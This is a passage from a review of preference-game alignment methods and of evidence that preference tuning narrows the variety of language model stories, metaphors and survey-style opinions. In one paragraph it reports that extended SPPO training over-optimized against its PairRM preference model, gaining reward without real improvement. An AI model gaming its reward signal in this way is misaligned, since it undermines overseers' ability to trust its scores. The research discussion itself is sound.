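The table has no row for the untrained model, so it can't show whether either method made answers more or less varied than they were at the start. SPPO's score hardly moved between rounds 1 and 3. With the ordinary KL penalty, wording became more varied each round, which wouldn't obviously happen if the penalty only preserved the starting model's variety. Tang and colleagues suggest that a reference policy with many distinct high-probability answers can pull the trained policy towards several of them.

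That may be right, but self-BLEU measures only wording. Answers can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning, as happened over the training of Olmo 3.

### How strong was the penalty?

A short calculation suggests that the gain had little to do with the equilibrium. Tang and colleagues implement the ordinary KL penalty as a squared difference in log probability, with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.5. For a text $y$, the loss is then

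$$\left( \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta \left( P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right)^2 + \lambda \left( \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \right)^2$$

Minimizing this separately for each text gives a weighted average. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the new log probability is two thirds SPPO's target and one third the log probability under the reference policy. Repeated rounds settle where

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac{\eta}{\lambda} \left( P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right)$$

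Up to normalization, this is the equilibrium of the penalized game with $\tau = \lambda/\eta$. If RSPO kept SPPO's default step size of 1,000, as the description of the method implies, $\tau$ is 0.0005. If the starting model gave two answers equally often and one was preferred 51 to 49, that answer would end up almost 500 million times as likely as the other.

A penalty this weak does almost nothing to preserve the range of answers at the equilibrium, but it reduces how far the model moves during training. If payoffs stayed constant, three exact rounds with the penalty would move the log odds between two answers 47% as far as SPPO would. A real network moves much less than in either calculation, but the penalty still pulls it back at every update. The improvement in self-BLEU is therefore best read as an effect on a short, unfinished run. The convergence theorem for RSPO doesn't cover such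 a run, because it requires a step size no larger than the penalty strength.

Longer runs would be more informative about collapse. Tang and colleagues extended SPPO to nine rounds and found that its win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third, then fell to 22.9% in the eighth. The average answer nearly doubled in length from the first round to the ninth. They attributed the decline to over-optimization, meaning that the model learned to score better with PairRM in ways that didn't improve its scores from GPT-4 Turbo. The self-BLEU table stops at round 3, just before the decline.

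In a two-dimensional synthetic example, many points along a curve are equally good and the reference policy is uniform. SPPO collapsed to a single point, while the version with a penalty kept producing points all along the curve. This matches the earlier argument about ties. However, the choice of reference policy favors the version with the penalty, because a uniform policy has no bias for the trained policy to inherit.

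### Why the swapped penalty disappointed

In the poem game, the swapped KL penalty protected rare answers much better than the ordinary one. But in this experiment, adding the swapped penalty to the ordinary one made the wording less varied, raising self-BLEU from 0.691 to 0.714.

A plausible reason is how Tang and colleagues estimated it. They sampled texts from the current policy and weighted each by $\mu(y)/\pi(y)$, its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. A text the policy has stopped producing is never sampled, so it contributes nothing. A text the policy rarely produces gets a huge weight, but they clipped large values at 10 to keep training stable. Together, sampling and clipping remove most of the pressure to bring rare answers back, and Tang and colleagues attribute the lower diversity to the clipping.

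Tang and colleagues also built a version that samples from the reference policy instead, which avoids the problem. The diversity table does not include this version, so the experiment does not test whether a penalty that acts like mutation protects rare answers in a real language model.

### Higher win rates without cycles

Some of the researchers who developed the optimistic update had already developed a simpler method, INPO. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mirror descent method in which each step includes a KL penalty towards the reference policy, and the network learns directly from pairs of winning and losing answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and trained it for three rounds. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers, ran a knockout tournament judged by an 8-billion-parameter preference model, and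 trained on the overall winner and loser.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO won 42.6% of comparisons, against 32.8% for SPPO, 28.5% for a version of DPO repeated over several rounds, and 16.0% for the starting model. Removing the KL penalty from INPO lowered its win rate by only one point, to 41.6%, whereas the ordinary KL penalty in RSPO added nearly six points.

A second version of the experiment replaced the preference model with a Bradley-Terry reward model. INPO's win rate was still 37.6%, compared with 28.3% for repeated DPO on the same reward model. Preferences computed from a Bradley-Terry model never form a cycle, so most of INPO's advantage over DPO appeared where mixing answers offers no advantage in the game. Using the preference model added another 5 points, which might be due to cycles but could equally be due to its greater accuracy on standard tests.

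These results are strong evidence that the training method works well. They provide little evidence for or against the diversity argument for it, because the main experiments measured win rates and benchmark scores.

### Many players, one kind of answer?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) focus more on diversity in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, and claim that their method, MNPO, covers diverse preferences better. In MNPO, a policy competes against several opponents at once. One version uses the policy's own past checkpoints as opponents. Another trains three policies together, each with its own reward model, to imitate raters who disagree about what makes a good answer.

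The experiments used Gemma-2-9B-it, trained for three rounds with a KL penalty in the objective. Reward models supplied all the preferences. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the version with past checkpoints had a win rate of 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.1% for INPO and 56.0% for SPPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical prompts, its win rate was 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO and 43.9% for SPPO. The policies trained with different reward models did about as well.

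MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval depends on which model judges the answers. Averaged over repeated runs, the lead was 4.8 points with an older GPT-4, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini.

Wu, Huang and colleagues evaluate each policy separately on general benchmarks, so none of this measures coverage. Coverage could be tested directly by checking whether the three policies give different answers to the same prompt, or whether one policy's answers satisfy all three reward models. The version with past checkpoints also takes its preferences from a single reward model, so its training run had none of the circular preferences that motivate the method.

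They also argue that the multiplicative update prevents premature collapse because it keeps every probability above zero, but the thief metaphor's probability was still above zero when it appeared in only one answer in 22,000.

The method may even favour consensus, because it combines the opponents' policies by a geometric mean before applying the preferences. Suppose one opponent gives answers A and B equally often, and another gives A once in 10,000 answers and B the rest of the time. An ordinary average would give A 25% of the time, but the geometric mean gives it about 1%. An answer that one opponent gives often and another almost never gives therefore starts the next step with a low probability. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the policies may not differ that much.

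### An equilibrium without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes a method, Best-of-Nash, that computes an equilibrium when a user asks a question, without changing the model. It samples 64 answers from the starting model, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves for the mix of answers that no single answer in the sample beats. It then draws the reply from that mix. This avoids two of the problems with self-play, because no network has to learn the equilibrium and there are no training updates that could circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

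Tests of the method used a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, with 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies against reference answers. Counting a draw as half a win, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on requests for help, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on general instructions.

Picking the answer with the highest average win rate in the sample did nearly as well, at 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%. To find out why, Hosseini and colleagues checked how often that answer also beat every other answer individually, and found that it did in 73.8% of samples. In those samples, the answer is a majority winner and the equilibrium is pure.

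This is useful evidence on how often a majority winner exists for real prompts. The true figure for these samples could be higher than 73.8%, because a majority winner doesn't always have the highest average. At most about a quarter of the samples had a cycle at the top. If three people ranked 64 answers at random, a majority winner would exist only about a third of the time, so the data look much more orderly than the random models behind the optimistic theorem.

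This evidence is limited because the preferences came from a learned model, which may miss cycles that real people would produce, and all 64 answers came from one language model. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how many answers had nonzero weight in the remaining samples, so those mixes might contain many answers or only three.

Users can get different replies even when the equilibrium within each sample is pure, because the method draws 64 new answers for each request. If the starting model gives the best possible answer 1% of the time, that answer appears in 47% of samples, so users receive it about 47% of the time. This variety shrinks as the sample grows.

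The paper also includes a small training experiment, in which fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B with Nash-MD for one pass, with a KL penalty of 0.01, raised its win rate on requests for help from 34.2% to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% from the same starting model with the same preference model, so training achieved less than half of the improvement available from choosing among the model's existing answers. The comparison is inexact because the judge was a different model, but it too suggests that the trained policy stopped well short of the equilibrium.

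### What a decisive comparison would need

RSPO's self-BLEU table is the main direct evidence on how these methods affect variety, but it measures only the wording of answers to ordinary prompts. The other useful evidence comes from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who trained a model to name its favourite colour and measured the answers themselves, with only three colours allowed. Self-play kept all three only when preferences formed a cycle. Neither experiment can show whether self-play narrows viewpoints more than reward-based training does.

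A better test would train both ways from the same starting model, with the same preference model, prompts, number of samples and number of updates. The reward-based training could score each answer by its average win rate against the starting model, as Munos and colleagues did in their fixed-opponent version. They already had two sets of models that differed only in the opponent, so counting the distinct kinds of summary that each set produced would have been an easy first step.

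The methods should be compared at equal distance from the starting model, or at equal win rate. Otherwise, whichever method moves the model less will look better at preserving variety. Setting $\beta$ equal to $\tau$ doesn't ensure either match, because the two coefficients are in different units. Sampling temperature and answer length also need to match.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because if most have a majority winner, both methods should drop the minority answers, and an average over all prompts could hide a difference between the methods on the few prompts with cycles. Researchers could have people compare every pair of main answers to each prompt, then report results separately for prompts with a majority winner, a cycle or a near-tie. Saving the model at many points in training would show whether an answer disappeared before the model reached an equilibrium that includes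 it. Repeating the runs from a second starting model with the opposite bias would show how much the final mix of answers depended on the starting model.

Finally, the results need to include the untrained model, and the samples need to be large. With 16 answers per prompt, as in the RSPO experiment, a viewpoint that the model still expresses 5% of the time will be missing from 44% of samples. With 200 answers, it will almost never be missing.

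## Stories and metaphors after preference tuning

Almost nobody has measured the creative range of a language model trained by self-play. The evidence on style and storytelling comes instead from reward-based training, which includes RLHF, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This evidence is still relevant to preference games because they start from the same kind of model and learn from the same kind of rater. If supervised fine-tuning or the raters' taste narrows a model's answers, replacing the reward with a game won't by itself widen them.

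### Which stage removes the variety

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarizing texts and following instructions. They measured variety among answers to the same prompt in three ways: distinct word sequences, distance in meaning between sentence embeddings, and the output of a classifier that checks whether two answers contradict each other. They also compared answers across prompts, because a model may open every reply the same way. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their answers were significantly less varied. However, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the 2023 experiments found less variety in summaries but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

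Comparing the models from two training stages doesn't show how much variety the first stage had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the effects of each stage in Olmo 3. Its reasoning version lost most of its variety of meaning in supervised tuning and little in DPO. A second version, Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. Supervised tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, DPO another 23 percentage points and reinforcement learning 5 more. Both versions ended with about a third of the base model's variety.

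The difference probably comes from the training examples. The reasoning version learned from text written by two other language models, whereas Instruct learned from several sources. Instruct started from the reasoning version's supervised model, and retraining on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The reasoning version had little variety left for DPO to remove, so its small loss at that stage doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

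On story prompts, the effective number of distinct answers among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both final versions. A language model acting as judge preferred the final versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept almost all their variety on stories, but won only about half their comparisons with the base model. These models were rewarded for maths, code and following instructions, so their results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does when it rewards good stories.

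Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed a larger Olmo model through the same stages. They cut human-written stories short at one of four points, had the model write the rest five times, and compared the results with the original endings. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker*.

The stage that did most of the damage depends on the measure. Across different stories, the variance of the base model's style was six times that of the human writers. Supervised tuning brought it down to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO to about half. Among the five endings to a single opening, supervised tuning removed only 17% of the base model's variance, and about 40% was left after DPO. A preference game concerns the spread of answers to one prompt, so the second measure is the relevant one, and on that measure preference tuning did more of the narrowing. (The change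 of format also confuses the first step, because the base model simply continued the text while the later models received a chat instruction. DPO's share doesn't have this problem.)

The base model wasn't a good standard either. Conflict appeared in 47% of its sentences, compared with 20% of those in the human endings and 7.5% of the final model's. By Li and colleagues' own figures, then, the final model was closer to the human endings on conflict (12.5 points too low) than the base model was (27 points too high), although they describe it as further from human writing. For neutral sentences, the two models were about equally far off, in opposite directions.

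The comparison of sources is more informative. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for 41% of sentences in *New Yorker* endings and 23% in endings from a free self-publishing site. When the final model continued the same stories, the shares for the three sources differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. The model wrote much the same kind of ending regardless of the source. The experiment did not measure whether readers minded.

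### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four current models for a story 5,000 times, with no further instructions. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a large collection of recent novels.

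One of the four models was an Olmo 3 model, whose training data could be searched. Under 4% of the stories in its data for supervised and later training contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0% in supervised tuning to 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, which is still far below 88%.

A modest preference would be enough to close the gap. Suppose a model writes such stories 4% of the time before preference training. An RLHF run that reached its optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share to 88% if 63% of raters preferred them to other stories. A preference game at $\tau = 0.008$, the setting that Munos and colleagues used, would reach the same share if only 54% did. Nobody has measured this preference. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. The obvious next step would be to compare those with the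 rejected stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and towards whatever is safest.

### Time is a river

The best-known evidence that models write alike comes from the prompt behind the river and thief example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They embedded the answers, projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

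Each model then answered 100 open-ended prompts, again 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (An answer can contain several metaphors.) They also labelled 2,150 answers that the original researchers had shared. In that set, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief came second with 4.5%, and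 weaving appeared in 3.3%.

The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor, the river, and a long tail of rare ones, with no second cluster around the weaver. They were more concentrated than if they had split into two equal clusters. Much of the tail came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim, because its metaphors were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

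Their second objection is that two answers to the same prompt can exceed the 0.8 similarity threshold even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, length and tone. Among same-prompt pairs with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but the gap is far smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The lowest similarities between models, around 0.71, are about the same as the median for pairs with different ideas.

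The original paper's wording varies between versions. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version in which the answers form "just two primary clusters", while another describes two visible regions in the projection and includes the caveat that random pairs aren't a matched baseline.

There is still no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might do so as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

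Many models, given a plain request, use the same metaphor most of the time. This is unlikely to be chance, because models that each drifted at random towards one of several equally good metaphors would have settled on different ones. A shared influence is more likely, such as similar pretraining text, text copied from other models or similar tastes among raters. The experiments tested only finished models, so they can't show which of these influences matters or whether the river metaphor was already dominant before preference tuning.

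Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Within each model, the poet prompt led to a 66% increase in a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Rewording reliably makes the most common idea less frequent, but it may not add many new ideas.

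### Raters who like the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of INPO, argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters are partly responsible. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward for an answer contains a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \mu(y)$$

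Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, the base model's probability $\mu(y)$ stands in for how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF policy gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Training on an unbiased reward would preserve the base model's probability ratios between equally good answers. With the bias, training raises those ratios to a power greater than 1, so common answers become more common.

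To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They usually did, and the estimates were clearly above zero, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may not be bias, because predictable text is often clearer, and a clearer answer is more helpful even when it is no more correct.

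It is also hard to tell how much narrowing to expect from these numbers, because the estimate uses log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Suppose the base model gives a river metaphor 60% of the time and a thief metaphor 40%. If we use 0.57 directly with $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 and the river metaphor's share rises to 94%. If the bonus instead depends on the average log probability per token in a 20-token answer, the exponent is only about 1.3 and the share rises to 63%.

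That uncertainty doesn't change the outcome in a preference game without a penalty. Even under the weaker reading, the bias turns a tie between the metaphors into a preference of about 50.3 to 49.7 for the river, so the Nash policy never gives the thief. A slight bias toward familiar answers can break a tie between equally good ones, always in favour of what the starting model already preferred.

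The paper's remedy leaves the model unchanged and has the user ask for five answers with their probabilities, on the theory that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied list. The table shows the average distance in meaning between answers, as a percentage.

| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
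| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Simply asking for a list produced more than half of the gain in each case, and nearly 90% of it for jokes. Human raters also found the answers more varied, and the quality of the poems stayed about the same.

These results qualify a conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues, who hold that changes made when a model is used can't recover lost variety on their own. They tested one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, and it didn't help. A model that always gives the same joke when asked for one can evidently still produce others when asked for five, although most users ask for only one. Preference training changes the probabilities of answers to one kind of request, and the alternatives may remain likely under another.

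### When supervised tuning misses in the other direction

Supervised tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance of a collision, meaning that two independent answers to a prompt are the same. If people compare time to a river 60% of the time and a thief 40%, two of their answers collide with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A model that splits 90 to 10 between these metaphors collides 82% of the time, 1.6 times the human rate. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four metaphors is too varied, because it collides only 25% of the time, about half the human rate.

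For the choice of a single token, let $p$ be the target distribution, $q$ the model's distribution after tuning, and $b$ the average error in the model's probabilities over many repeated tuning runs. The expected difference in collisions is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i q_i^2\Big] - \sum_i p_i^2 = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The first two terms on the right can't be negative. A model tuned on few examples copies chance patterns in its sample, which makes it repeat itself. The last term can have either sign. It is negative if the model starts with too little probability on the answers people commonly give, and it can then outweigh the other two.

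The researchers tuned four small models on survey answers and on human solutions to programming problems. Before tuning, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents. On the programming problems, the models repeated themselves 0.74 to 1.64 times as often as people did, so some were too varied. With more examples, the models' repetition rates moved closer to the human rates, whether they had started above or below them.

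Part of the reason is the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised tuning reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, the swapped form that protected rare answers in the poem game. The researchers prove that the gap in collision rates is at most the square root of this divergence.

More data helps a model give varied answers only if the data are varied. Olmo 3's reasoning version trained on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, and a model that perfectly copied two repetitive teachers would still be repetitive. Surveys and programs are also very different from fiction, where the target would be the whole range of stories that people might write.

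### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

A model that improves has to give up its bad answers, and some loss of variety follows. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, calculate how much for board games, where a program can list every best move. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are equally good and best, and the model picks one of the best with probability $p$. Its entropy is highest when it spreads $p$ evenly over the best moves and the rest evenly over the others:

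$$H_{\max} = -p \log_2 \frac{p}{k} - (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{n-k}$$

If a position has six legal moves and two of them are best, a random player uses all six equally. A player who chooses a best move 90% of the time can have at most 3.0 effective moves, and a perfect player at most 2. Perfect accuracy therefore requires the drop from six to two, but it doesn't require the further drop to one that occurs if the model always plays the same best move.

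Researchers tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on tic-tac-toe and three variants. Variety fell in the first few passes through the data, well before accuracy was high, and the models ended up far below the maximum possible variety. Showing the model every best move for each position, instead of one, kept it closer to that maximum. Having the model reason before moving reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, often with no gain in accuracy. The researchers drew only eight moves per position, so they could measure at most eight effective moves. On the largest board, which has 25 squares, this limit probably explains some of the gap for weak players.

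The same reasoning suggests that answers to the metaphor prompt need little narrowing. Nearly every coherent metaphor is acceptable, so $k$ is almost as large as $n$ once the model has stopped producing nonsense. For fiction, nobody can list the good answers, and people disagree about which ones are good enough. The closest practical substitute for such a list is to measure variety only among outputs that pass a quality threshold, as Shypula and colleagues do.

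### Rewarding different answers

Training can preserve the thief metaphor if it rewards answers for something besides how often they win. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a 2026 paper, adds a reward for variety with a method called MoDA. During training, six copies of the same model answer each prompt, differing only in an instruction such as "You are role 3". Each answer gets one reward for quality and another for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. Six river metaphors would therefore get almost no reward for variety, and one copy could increase its reward by switching to the thief.

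Rewarding difference alone would encourage nonsense, so an answer gets the second reward only if it passes a quality threshold. For each prompt, the researchers set the threshold using a reward model's scores for five answers from the untrained model. They also penalized excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make an answer look different.

After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. On a set of creative and scientific prompts, the average distance in meaning between answers rose by 156%. Training rewarded this distance directly, so the count of shades is the more independent check. Accuracy on seven general tests, including maths and factual questions, rose by 10 percentage points. This shows that the model kept its other skills, but the tests don't measure whether its more unusual stories were as good as its usual ones.

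MoDA also differs from MARA because it spreads variety across roles, while MARA raises the rewards of rare good answers within a single policy. If the user gives no role, the model answers in its standard way, which suits a question with one right answer. But a person who types "Write a metaphor about time" into an ordinary chat window gets the extra variety only if the developer assigns the roles.

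## Answers to contested questions

In the earlier example, 40% of people most wanted a city to ban cars from its centre, 25% wanted it to charge drivers to enter, and 35% opposed a ban. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes three approaches a model could take to such a question. Under distributional pluralism, it could argue for a ban in 40% of its answers, for a charge in 25% and against a ban in 35%. Under Overton pluralism, it could set out all three positions in every answer. Under steerable pluralism, it could adapt to the person asking, for example by giving the traders' case to a shopkeeper who wants it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these terms and counts personalization as steerable pluralism.

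A model that always argues for the charge does badly on the distributional standard, since 75% of people would have picked something else. A model that always writes the same essay covering all three positions fully meets the Overton standard, but it also fails the distributional standard because it never takes any of the sides people take.

In a preference game, the essay is a fourth answer. Suppose everyone ranks it second, behind their own favourite. It then beats the case for a ban 60 to 40, the case for a charge 75 to 25 and the case against a ban 65 to 35. The essay is a majority winner, so the Nash policy always gives it, and every reader sees all three positions. But if support for a ban rises to 51%, the case for a ban beats the essay 51 to 49, and the Nash policy gives only the case for a ban. The equilibrium provides Overton pluralism only if a balanced answer wins a majority against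 each one-sided answer. The roadmap warns that people tend to like assertive answers, which would favour one-sided ones.

### Whose opinions do models reflect?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls, and read off the probability that each model gave to each option. Their score for a question with $N$ options is

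$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of places along the scale that probability has to move to turn the model's distribution into the public's. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the general population than any model was. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

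Models tuned on human feedback tended to do worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The study found that tuning moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but only relative to other groups. The score for how well the model matched very conservative respondents fell from 0.77 with the base model davinci to 0.66 with text-davinci-003. The score for liberals also fell, from 0.77 to 0.72, because the tuned model reduced them to their most common view.

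Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which group to imitate when answering 500 contentious questions. Most models then matched the group a little better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

The roadmap's own tests on newer models mostly gave similar results. On a set of international survey questions, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after, where 0 is a perfect match. However, the tests are multiple-choice, so a model that would normally discuss several positions gets no credit for doing so.

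### Fewer sides or longer answers?

Lake and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, five times each. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4 classified the answers. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no". The chat version gave many more answers that presented both sides, and its five answers to a question usually took the same stance. Its answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's.

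Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat models' answers to 50 open-ended questions to find out whether tuning had removed anything useful. When the base model's answer contained something that the chat model had left out, GPT-4 usually rated that answer unhelpful. The researchers conclude that tuning mostly filters out poor material and combines the rest into a single answer, so distributional pluralism falls and Overton pluralism rises.

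This is a good reason not to treat every fall in variety as a loss of viewpoints. But the label "both" is coarse. An essay for and against a car ban would get that label even if it never mentioned a charge for driving, or gave one side a single sentence.

The experiment also suggests that preference training isn't needed for the change. Adding three example questions and answers to the base model's prompt, without any training, made its stances more consistent too. Part of the narrowing may come from answering as a helpful assistant.

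### Knowing opinions and expressing them

Earlier surveys of models often mixed up the ability to answer as an individual respondent with the ability to estimate how a population answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in three base models and their tuned versions, using 59 Pew questions about economics. For the first, the model answered each question many times in free text, and a language model sorted the answers into the survey's options. For the second, the model directly predicted what percentage of people chose each option. The researchers ran both tasks for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

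The table gives the average error, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match the real survey.

| | Answering as individuals: base | Answering as individuals: tuned | Predicting percentages: base | Predicting percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

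The base models were much better at answering as individuals, while the tuned models were generally a little better at predicting percentages. Despite this lead, the base models had a lower error than giving every option equal probability (0.27) in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that treats neighbouring options as similar, they beat the equal split in 20 of 21.

The base models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them, which suggests that the tuned models were reproducing stereotypes. A developer who relied on steerable pluralism might therefore give a conservative user a caricature of conservative opinion.

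Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar split in GPT-4o. They had the model answer 100 survey questions as each of 100 personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an error of 0.46. Asking the model once per question for the percentage of people choosing each answer cut the error to 0.22. When they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases, though it should vary because each persona stands for everyone with those six attributes. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that the percentages a model states are closer to human opinion than its own answer probabilities.

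Tuned models therefore still have information about minority opinions, but someone who simply asks for an opinion is unlikely to see them.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much each training stage increases error, using five artificial tasks such as simulating a fair coin. For the open model OLMo 2, the error was 0.24 before tuning, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training contributed about equally. Mistral 7B's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe its tuning as supervised only. So preference training adds to the error but doesn't account for all of it.

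### Predicting what people do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether models can predict what people do in games, rather than what they say in surveys. They collected 120 pairs of base and tuned models and gave each model the history of a game up to a person's decision. They then checked how well the model's probability of a choice, such as accepting an offer, correlated with what the person chose. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, excluding pairs with unusable predictions.

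| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-choice games, played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-choice games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's decisions better when people played repeatedly, while tuned models did better on single decisions. The same pattern appeared within games. In the first round of bargaining, the tuned model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the tuned model in 4.

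Shapira and colleagues propose that tuned models predict what people approve of because raters reward cooperative and fair behaviour. People bluff, retaliate and hold grudges in a long game, but in a single decision they act more in line with the textbook solution, and tuned models' predictions were closer to that solution. Textbook games are also common in training data, which may help explain the tuned models' advantage on them. The reversal rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that tuning just makes models worse at predicting people.

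The result is only indirect evidence about variety of viewpoint. A correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices, so a model can score well even if its probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough. Many of the human players were also facing a language model without knowing it.

### Training on a spread of answers

If ordinary tuning narrows the distribution, another kind of tuning might widen it again. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, including opinion surveys, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many answers in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict only the answers. It must predict the first answer from the description alone, so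 it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer whose opinions it is predicting.

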